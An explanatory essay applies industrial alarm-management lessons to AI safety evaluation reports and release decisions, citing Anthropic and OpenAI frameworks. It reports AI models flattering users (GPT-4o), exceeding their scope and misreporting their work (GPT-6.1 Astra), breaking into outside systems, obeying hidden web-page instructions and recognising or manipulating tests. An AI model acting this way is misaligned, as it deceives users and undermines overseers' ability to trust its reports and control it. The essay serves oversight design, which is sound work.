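# Designing AI Safety Evaluation Reports That Do Not Mislead Decision-Makers

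## Who relies on safety evaluation reports, and what control rooms can teach them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Some evaluations measure capability, for example whether the model can find an unknown flaw in a company's software and use it to break in. Others measure behaviour, such as how often the model deceives its users, or test whether someone can get past the safeguards around the model. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model and repeat some afterwards.

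The people who approve, delay, restrict or withdraw a model rarely work from the raw results, relying instead on a document or screen that someone else has prepared. Operators in refineries and power stations have worked this way for decades. The engineers and regulators responsible for their control rooms have learned, partly from past explosions, how a display can keep a competent person from seeing what matters. Whether those lessons also apply to releasing an AI model is an open question, and the answer varies by lesson.

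### The reports and the people who read them

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A risk report is a newer document, published periodically, that gives the developer's overall judgement of the risks its models pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets detailed rules for risk reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

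Anthropic acknowledges that its system cards and risk reports share much of their content. A system card accompanies a model's release, while risk reports come out every three to six months. Each risk report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, plus certain models that only Anthropic's staff use. The reports have to go beyond test results. For each threat, Anthropic states how much risk remains after the safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

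A monitoring dashboard is a screen that gathers signals from a model in use. Most of the monitoring is automatic. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public policy log (2026) describes a planned system, structured like a flowchart, in which a small model that needs little compute scans the traffic, a more capable model examines whatever looks suspicious, and human reviewers take the cases that need judgement. Monitoring can also start well before a model's public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes confining models to sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, monitoring them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse at scale after public release.

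Both executives and regulators read safety evaluation reports. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider circulation. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information on risks, harms and safeguards, and developers would get it only if they contributed reports of their own.

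In their proposal, Kolt and colleagues list possible actions for each reader. A government office that learns of a new dangerous capability could consult its own specialists, demand more information, commission further tests or recommend a change in the rules. A rival developer could check its own models for the same capability and tighten its safeguards. Although the same finding calls for different actions from different readers, developers tend to write one long system card for everybody.

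### From a test result to an approval

Suppose Anthropic's testers find, shortly before a release, that a new model gives real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known chemical weapon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has a capability threshold for this case. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

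The company can still release a model that crosses that line, but it commits to using classifiers (programs that screen prompts and replies) at least as robust as its first generation, exempting only trusted users, continually trying to break the safeguards, and keeping security controls around the model itself. Its experts then move from assessing what the model can do to assessing how much risk remains with those protections in place.

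For a risk report, the policy lays out the route from there:

1. Subject experts inside the company assess the risks and write the draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The report goes, with that feedback attached, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any deployment that depends on it.
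4. They then share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that has a role in the company's governance.

Two people normally make the decision, and the board and the trust are told afterward. The only exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves.

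The four steps above apply to the risk report, which leaves an easily missed gap because models also come out between risk reports. For those releases, the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving deployment on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The argument for releasing a particular model may still rest mainly on a system card, for which the policy prescribes much less.

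OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The framework dates from April 2025 and may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. At both companies, the people closest to the tests advise a few executives, who make the decision and learn about the tests largely from the report.

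### What counts as an alarm

Process engineers use the word "alarm" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean anything that beeps or turns red. Under a short set of principles published by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an industrial alarm directs the operator's attention to a condition that needs timely assessment or action. It is useful and relevant to that operator, has a defined response, and sounds early enough for the operator to carry out that response before things get worse. The alarm system as a whole has to suit what people can and cannot do.

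Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector, says that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define what the operator should do in response. It may still be worth recording as information. Much of what appears in red on dashboards, or under "key findings" in a report, would fail this test. For example, a report might state that a model resisted 96% of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards), down from 98%. That result becomes an alarm only if a named person must do something about the drop by a certain time.

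Even a good alarm works only if the operator notices it, works out the cause, chooses a response and carries it out correctly in time. The operator can fail at any of these steps while the equipment works perfectly. Human Factors 101 records its author's view as an inspector that protection against major hazards must therefore not depend on a person answering an alarm. The same caution applies to a safeguard plan that ends with "escalate to human reviewers".

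Three documents set out how to manage alarms across the life of a plant. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, first published in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, issued in 2009 and revised in 2016. IEC 62682 is the international standard that grew out of it, first published in 2014 and revised in 2022. They overlap heavily: the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), takes its life cycle from IEC 62682. It also treats alerts, events and prompts as separate functions that resemble alarms. (AI companies use "alert" more loosely, for any item that a monitoring system flags for human attention.)

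The life cycle begins with an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what the site will count as an alarm and who is responsible for the system. Engineers then identify possible alarms and review each one in a step called rationalization, where they either justify and rank it or reject it. Detailed design and implementation follow, then operation and maintenance. Throughout the life cycle, the site also measures the system's performance, controls changes to it, and periodically audits the whole process. A company that thinks about its dashboard only when choosing the layout skips most of these steps.

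### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

British regulators became stricter about alarms after an explosion at an oil refinery in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the official investigation. On a Sunday morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which had to shut down. During the morning, staff also shut down every unit in the adjoining cracking complex except the fluidised catalytic cracker.

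In that remaining unit, a valve on the outlet of a process vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing in until the vessel filled and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipework leading to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off excess gas. A drum on that line was meant to catch stray liquid, but it was not built for such a quantity. Its outlet pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm had first upset the plant. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

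Operators missed a filling vessel for five hours, in large part because of the alarms. For much of that time an alarm arrived every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101, and in the last 11 minutes before the explosion two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 of them, or 25 a minute. EEMUA 191 later advised fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The operators also couldn't use priority to find the alarm that mattered, because most of the system's 2,040 alarms were ranked "high", including many that were there only for information.

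HSE also found that the control panel graphics lacked an overview of the process, so the operators had no single display on which to compare what was entering the vessel with what was leaving it. Alarms were only one cause. Maintenance had been poor, someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A better alarm list would not have fixed the faulty valve, but it would have given the operators a better chance of noticing the fault.

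The investigators recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, that a site have no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. A follow-up study for the regulator visited 15 chemical and power plants, surveyed 96 operators and concluded that the same problems were widespread. The problems persisted long after the guidance was published. In September 2022, 28 years after Milford Haven, a fire killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo in the United States. Chemistry World reported that federal investigators counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 50 every ten minutes. The investigators found that the alarms distracted the operators and delayed their response to critical ones.

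### How far the comparison carries

A release decision has some of the same features. Under the Anthropic policy, a risk report documents capability tests, behaviour tests and safeguards for every model in scope, then analyses each threat in turn. That is a lot of information for a chief executive to weigh while running a company. If the report gives all of it equal weight, the reader has a similar problem to the operators with 2,040 alarms, most of them at the same priority, though with more time to respond.

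The valve is an even closer parallel. Executives cannot see inside a model, so they have to trust an indicator, as the operators did with the pipe. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own practice and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. A model tested this way can score low on a task it is able to do, and a reader cannot tell that score from an accurate one. Anthropic had noted the gap in an internal report and judged a large underestimate unlikely, but an executive who saw only the scores would have had no reason to ask about it.

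The comparison with control rooms starts to weaken when it comes to time. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. Two weeks later, on 1 September, after the company had gathered more evidence and run further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

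Those announcements came two weeks apart, and the first signs appeared even earlier. Nobody at OpenAI had to process 25 signals a minute to reach that judgement, so a limit such as ten alarms in ten minutes has no direct use in a release report. Unlike the refinery's operators, the decision-makers could also order another test and wait for the result. In a process like this, it is more likely that nobody closely reads the page containing an important result, or that each committee member assumes another has checked it. Control room research is less useful for preventing the second failure because it mostly studies one or two people at a console. Anthropic's procedure reduces that problem somewhat by naming the two officers who decide.

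The tests themselves are a bigger difference. A pressure vessel has a limit that engineers can calculate, and operators on every shift agree on what the gauge measures. Anthropic, by contrast, says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold. One way to meet its threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, so effective scale grows ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring two such years' growth, or 81-fold. Applying this test means estimating how fast progress would have gone without the AI, then deciding how much of the difference automation explains, and competent people will disagree about both. In February 2026, when it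 judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of this threshold, Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A stuck valve cannot detect an inspection, but Anthropic warns in its policy that AI models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that much of the key evidence about a model may eventually be suspect as a result. Alarm standards deal with faulty sensors, but they were not written for sensors that might behave well because an inspection is in progress.

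Engineers choose alarm settings before an upset, without knowing what the readings will be. Safety reports are written after the results are in, by people at a company that wants to ship, and they can choose what to put first and how to word it. Refineries have commercial pressure too, as the attempt to keep the cracker running suggests, but at Milford Haven it did not affect how the alarms were worded. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can be at cross-purposes with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it has rules for choosing outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But a full outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls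 the first of those two conditions a very high bar. Most of what control rooms can teach concerns honest displays that people misread. Medicine and financial auditing have more relevant experience with displays whose writers would prefer one reading to another.

Monitoring a model in use is much closer to running the refinery. Signals arrive continuously, a few people watch them, and delay can be harmful. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of that name that tracks and stops model jobs, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time a person or program takes to notice the problem and decide to act. At Milford Haven, the operators had still not done both after five hours.

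## Deciding which results require action, and ranking them

In alarm rationalization, engineers review a plant's alarms one at a time and either justify and rank each one or reject it. A company can sort its safety evaluations the same way, ideally before the results arrive, while nobody knows which evaluations would delay the release.

### How rationalization works

Rationalization is a job for a group. In the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for industrial plants, engineers from several companies recommend a facilitator, experts from a range of disciplines, and feedback from the plant's operators. Suppose such a team reaches an alarm that sounds when the liquid in a process vessel rises too high. With made-up figures, its review might go like this:

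1. The team names the cause. Liquid is entering faster than it leaves, most likely because a valve on the outlet has stuck.
2. It describes what happens if nobody acts. The vessel overflows into pipework that cannot carry liquid.
3. It writes down the response, which is to cut the feed. If the best anyone can suggest is "be aware", the entry is information.
4. It names an owner, here the console operator, who has the control that cuts the feed. If only a maintenance crew could solve the problem, the message belongs with them.
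5. It works out the time available. The vessel takes 20 minutes to fill from the alarm level, and cutting the feed takes five minutes to have an effect, so the operator has 15 minutes to notice, understand and decide. If that is too short, the engineers lower the level at which the alarm sounds.
6. It sets a priority from the severity of the consequence and the time available, or it removes the alarm.

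Engineers set the alarm level by working back from the overflow and the time a person needs to respond. A threshold such as "the model resists 95% of jailbreaks" needs the same kind of reasoning. Someone has to say what rate would lead the company to act differently, and whether it could still do so before launch.

In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp (2016) calls priority a tie-breaker, which an operator uses only to decide what to deal with first when several alarms sound together. VanCamp, who worked for the control system vendor Emerson and voted on the committee behind ISA-18.2, also says the team should take reminders, "for your information" messages and duplicates off the list. For example, when a pump stops unexpectedly, an operator may get separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure, although only one thing has gone wrong.

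According to VanCamp, alarms tend to be ranked too high for several reasons. Some sites never rank them and leave every alarm at its default priority. Others use priority to label the type of harm, such as environmental damage or lost product. A more tempting mistake is to rank an alarm by the worst outcome that could eventually follow, for example if the operator responds wrongly, the automatic protection then fails, and someone else makes another error. Almost any alarm can lead to disaster after enough failures, so most alarms end up ranked as critical. VanCamp recommends ranking each alarm by its direct consequence instead.

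Evaluation teams face the same temptation, because a high score on any biology quiz can lead to a pandemic if every later safeguard fails. The remedy, ranking by direct consequence, is harder to justify for AI models. A refinery engineer can leave out the later failures because relief valves and automatic shutdowns have long service records, which safeguards on AI models lack. A company that ranks its capability tests by direct consequence is relying on those safeguards, so it should rank tests of the safeguards near the top.

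Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre allows an existing plant to start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. But if the mix of priorities is badly wrong, the plant needs the full review. Changing priorities one alarm at a time can then do harm, because a priority only means something in relation to the others.

### The usual targets and where they come from

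The usual advice is that about 80% of the alarms an operator receives should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Alarms should average one or two every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre explains this rate by assuming that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading start to recover. It concludes that if too many alarms are high priority, either the plant is "grossly unsafe" or someone has ranked them wrongly.

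Three standards give similar numbers, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. VanCamp says the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and calls the 80/15/5 split "conventional wisdom". In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), David Strobhar, an engineer who specialises in operator performance, said that the EEMUA figures were generally consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them.

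EEMUA's alarm limit for the first minutes of an upset has some measurement behind it. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study that used video of operators dealing with upsets in a realistic training simulator. From how often the operators did each task and how long it took, the researchers estimated that an alarm needs about 49 seconds of attention. Earlier work on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time, which gives about 61 seconds per alarm (49 / 0.8), or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. This calculation does not support the everyday rate or the split between priorities.

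Reising and Montgomery also collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles. About a third averaged fewer than one alarm every ten minutes, and another quarter averaged between one and two. Alarm rates were much higher during upsets. Only two consoles came close to staying under ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

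*Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), a bachelor's dissertation at the University of Southern Queensland, gives an example of how far the split between alarm priorities can depart from the recommended one. Guy analysed alarm records from February to April 2016 and concluded that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit of 5%. The monthly averages were 37%, 25% and 30%, so February was above that range. Guy counted every time an alarm sounded, so a few faulty sensors could have raised the share by going off repeatedly, and Guy warns that such alarms distort the measurements. These figures come from one student's analysis of three months of records and cannot show how common the problem is. They are consistent with the refinery at Milford Haven, where most alarms were ranked as high priority.

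### What happened when researchers tested the numbers

The Center for Operator Performance, a group of operating companies, vendors and academics, paid Louisiana State University to test the alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. Uhack (2010) describes the first experiment in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*. Thirty-nine engineering and construction students each worked through ten scenarios. The screen listed alarms in chronological order in five scenarios and grouped them by category in the other five.

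Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by Strobhar and the university's Craig Harvey, reports that the students responded about equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the slowdown, because students could spend less time on low-priority alarms and more on high-priority ones. Automation World put the improvement at about 40% at the highest alarm rate.

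In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011) then tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, using longer runs and higher alarm rates. The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, according to Chemical Processing. Alarms began to queue at 30 per ten minutes, as expected if operators take them one at a time, since 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes. Most of the professionals liked having alarms grouped by priority, but grouping improved their performance less than it had improved the students'.

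| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 25 |
| Alarms in ten minutes | 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 | 15, 20, 25 or 30 |
| Length of a run | Ten minutes | One hour |
| High, medium and low priority | One third each | 5%, 15% and 80% |
| High-priority alarms in ten minutes, at the highest rate | 6 or 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Benefit of grouping by priority | Large at 20 alarms | Smaller |

Training probably explains some of the difference. When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, they performed about the same as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes and were about twice as fast at 20. But the researchers had also changed the mix of priorities. Students had three or four high-priority alarms at ten alarms in ten minutes, while professionals had only one or two at 30. A person can pick out one urgent alarm from almost any list, but six or seven scattered among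 the rest take longer to find, so a display that groups them saves more time.

Strobhar and Harvey are right to suggest this explanation only tentatively, because the two experiments also differed in their participants, rates and length. The repeat session could have separated these effects if it had compared the displays with professionals facing the students' even mix, but the article gives only the professionals' speed in that session. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014) reports a later experiment at the same university, with 31 participants and rates of ten and 20, in which a revised grouped display gave the best results. This supports grouping but doesn't explain why it helped the professionals so little.

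Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the official targets are conservative. They also point out that their operators had nothing to do except answer alarms, which may be why 19 to 26 seconds was enough, whereas Reising and Montgomery reported 49. No run lasted longer than an hour, which is shorter than a real shift. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), the peer-reviewed version of the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute, shown in categories.

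The result about priorities is more useful to a committee deciding on a release than any alarm rate, although the evidence is only suggestive. Sorting helps most when the top category has many findings. If only two or three findings can stop a release, readers are likely to find them in most layouts, so a company gains more from keeping that category small than from designing a page to display 17 "critical" results.

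### A worked example with 40 results

In this invented example, a company plans to release an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computer. The company's evaluations produce 40 results, and an early draft of the report marks 17 of them as key findings. Before the final round of testing, the executive who will approve the release meets the evaluation leads, a safeguards engineer, and a facilitator who has no stake in the launch date.

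Urgency is measured against the release date. If harm could begin on the first day, and withdrawing the model would not undo it, the result has to block the release. If the company could still limit the harm after release, or if the result mainly affects how far to trust other results, a named person must respond to it in writing before the release decision. All other results are included for information and require no action.

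| Evaluation | Line set before testing | Response if the model crosses it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts attack the safeguards against weapons advice | One method that defeats them on most questions within 100 hours | Head of safeguards repairs them and retests | Blocks release |
| Attack on a simulated company network, safeguards on | One complete success in 50 attempts | Head of security restricts the model's tools and retests | Blocks release |
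| Actions outside the agent's permissions | More than 1 task in 1,000 | Head of training fixes the model and retests | Blocks release |
| Weapons help for novices, safeguards off | A clear gain over web search | Head of safeguards lists the protections now required | Written answer |
| False accounts of its own work | More than 15 tasks in 1,000 | Product lead explains how users would find out | Written answer |
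| Agreement with users' harmful plans | Any increase over the current model | Behaviour lead reviews a sample of conversations | Written answer |
| Obedience to instructions hidden in web pages | More than 1 attack in 100 | Head of security proposes limits on browsing | Written answer |
| Signs that the model recognises a test | More than 5% of transcripts | Evaluation lead lists the results to distrust | Written answer |
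| Poor replies to users at risk of suicide | More than 1 reply in 200 | Policy lead proposes a fix and a date | Written answer |
| Lowest refusal rate for harmful requests among eight languages | Below 90% | Language lead restricts or repairs that language | Written answer |
| Refusal rates in the other seven languages (7 results) | None | None | Information |
| Public benchmark scores in science and hacking (12 results) | None | None | Information |
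| Old collections of jailbreaks (5 results) | None | None | Information |
| Tone and style scores (6 results) | None | None | Information |

Three of the 40 results can block the release, seven can require a written answer, and 30 are for information only. The example is invented, so its closeness to an 80/15/5 split has no significance. That split would also make a bad quota, because if eight tests could each reveal irreversible harm on the first day, all eight belong in the top category. In that case, the company may have the AI equivalent of a grossly unsafe industrial plant.

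Most of the draft's 17 key findings were duplicates, like the three alarms from one stopped pump. The draft had marked several benchmark scores as key findings because biology and hacking sound dangerous. The team reclassified them as information because the novice trial and the simulated network test the same dangers more directly, and those tests already have a response and an owner. The team also combined the eight language results into one line under the weakest language, since an attacker would use that language. All 30 information results remain in an appendix.

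In the final results, the weapons safeguards hold for 100 hours and all 50 attacks on the network fail. But the agent acts outside its permissions in 4 tasks out of 1,000, four times the limit, and that blocks the release. Three other results need written answers. The agent gives a false account of its work in 21 tasks out of 1,000, it obeys hidden instructions slightly too often, and 9% of transcripts contain signs that it recognised a test. The executive now has four matters to deal with instead of 17. The signs of test recognition also make the network result less reassuring, because a model that recognised the network as a test might have held back in all 50 attempts.

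A company that sets its thresholds in advance can still set them too loosely. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that before changing an alarm system, a plant can work out how the past month or year of alarms would have looked under the new settings. An AI company could similarly apply its proposed thresholds to its last several releases. If the company came to regret one of those releases and no threshold would have stopped it, the thresholds are too loose or the company is measuring the wrong things.

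### Where developers' frameworks set the line

The most serious thresholds in developers' frameworks already work somewhat like rationalized alarms, with a stated condition and a response. OpenAI used one with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. By 7 August, it had told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Like an alarm that sounds before a vessel is full, this response came while OpenAI was still unsure.

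After OpenAI decided that the model met the Critical threshold, it strengthened the protections and released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that advanced cybersecurity work would initially be open only to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level and the most capable it has broadly deployed. Under OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means that the release needs stronger protections. A report should print that response beside the level, because an executive or journalist who reads "Critical" might reasonably assume that the release has to stop.

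In the worked example, the novice weapons trial has a threshold of the same type. A model that crosses it can still be released with the right safeguards, but failing a separate test of those safeguards can block release. Crossing Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons also leads to required protections. A reader who sees only the capability result learns which protections the model needs, but not whether they work.

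These thresholds cover only the most extreme harms. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework for legal compliance concerns foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A model that flatters unstable users or misreports its work could do a lot of damage without coming near either figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also notes that the company's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a report that calls a risk "below threshold" has to name the framework it uses.

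AI News reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements, after rigorous checks, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that holding back one model prevents less harm once a similar one is available. This provision has no counterpart in a refinery, where no engineer would raise the alarm level on a vessel because the plant next door runs its vessels fuller. If a company does move a threshold because of a rival's release, the decision-maker should see the old and new thresholds together.

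### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout finished, is an unusually frank company account of how the update passed review.

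The update combined several changes to training, including new ways of using feedback from users. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

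Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

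Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI staff called "vibe checks". Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good numbers. It launched the update, persuaded by the users who had tried the model, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

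The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. The test measured whether users approved of the model, and training had just begun to reward users' approval. A model that had become too eager to please would score well on such a test because of that fault. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more valuable than they seemed because they came from a different kind of observation. But nobody had decided in advance what should happen if testers disliked a model that users liked, so reviewers had to weigh the testers' unease against a page of good scores.

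OpenAI promised to consider deception, reliability, personality and similar issues as formal reasons to block a launch. It would do this even when A/B tests looked good, relying on indirect measurements or people's impressions if necessary. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would give interactive testing more weight in final decisions. It also planned to let users who wanted to give feedback join an early trial, and promised to list known limitations when announcing even minor updates.

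### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped a release because of how a model behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, in October 2026, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went further than users had asked without checking back for directions, and showed what the company considered high levels of deception.

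According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to give up a new product.

OpenAI had no release test in 2025 for the behaviour that went wrong, but in 2026 it had measured the relevant behaviour and held the model back. That decision fits the promise it made after GPT-4o, but the promise may not be the reason for it. Kanchwala describes months of scrutiny after OpenAI models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed Australia's health system database, so OpenAI had other reasons to be careful with an agent that exceeds its instructions.

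Jain's "bar" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have fixed a limit before the tests, or its leaders may have looked at two declines and decided they were too large. The published statements are consistent with either. The difference matters to a decision-maker because a limit fixed in advance still applies when the company is under less scrutiny and the next launch is more urgent.

The case also shows a weakness in the invented suite, which requires only a written answer when the agent gives a false account of its work. That may be enough when a person checks everything the agent does. But GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle complex tasks with less supervision, and users of such a model depend on its own account to find out what went wrong. False reporting should therefore block the release of that product.

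### When nobody has set a threshold

Fixed thresholds cover only the problems that someone thought of, and GPT-4o went wrong in a way that its release tests did not measure. The worked example has the same gap. It tests for agreement with harmful plans only because it was written after GPT-4o. A different shift in personality would show up, if at all, among the six tone and style scores, which nobody has to act on. OpenAI added a related caveat about its own tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in a correction six days after the model's release, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

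A company should keep fixed thresholds and add a second way for a concern to block a release, rather than drop the thresholds and let experienced people judge the whole picture. OpenAI's decision-makers used judgement on GPT-4o, and they launched despite knowing about the testers' unease, because the unease was vague and the numbers were good. Without thresholds, people who want to ship would weigh every bad result against the good ones, close to a launch date.

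OpenAI's promise to act on impressions is a start, but its post does not specify who weighs them or how soon that person must reply. Rationalization can supply those details. Any tester could file a concern in a few sentences, and the company would treat it like a result in the written-answer category. A named person outside the product team would have, say, three working days to investigate and reply. The reply could be a new test, a delay, or an explanation of why the concern does not matter. The release could not go ahead until that person replied, and the decision-maker would read both the reply and the concern in the tester's own words.

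If a GPT-4o tester had written that the new version agreed with everything, someone could have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad ideas and counted how often each version praised them. We can't know whether that would have stopped the update, but it would at least have turned the tester's impression into a number that decision-makers could consider alongside the A/B test.

People who test models can find something slightly off about every one of them, and if a company lets each complaint stop a launch, its testers will soon keep quiet or its managers will stop listening. Too many false alarms have a similar effect on operators. The company can keep concerns easy to raise by treating each one first as a question that needs an answer, and blocking the launch only if the answer is missing or bad. It should also count the concerns. If testers file 40 on every release, the company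 needs to rank them as it ranked the results. If they file none in a year, it is more likely that they think filing is useless than that they had no concerns.

A concern that proves justified should become a test with its own threshold, as OpenAI planned for sycophancy. Alarm engineers similarly use a plant's alarm records to decide what to review next. Every surprise will add to the list of tests, so reviewers also have to remove old tests during the same review.

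## Saying exactly what was measured

A company can set sensible thresholds and still make a bad decision if its executives misunderstand what a test measures. Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, misread an indicator in this way on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed when the pressure in the cooling system rose, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the control room's light for this valve showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close. The operators believed that the valve had closed and did not heed other signs of the leak.

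The plant had added the light only after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. The light worked correctly, unlike the display at Milford Haven, which showed its valve in the wrong state. The operators inferred more from the light than it measured.

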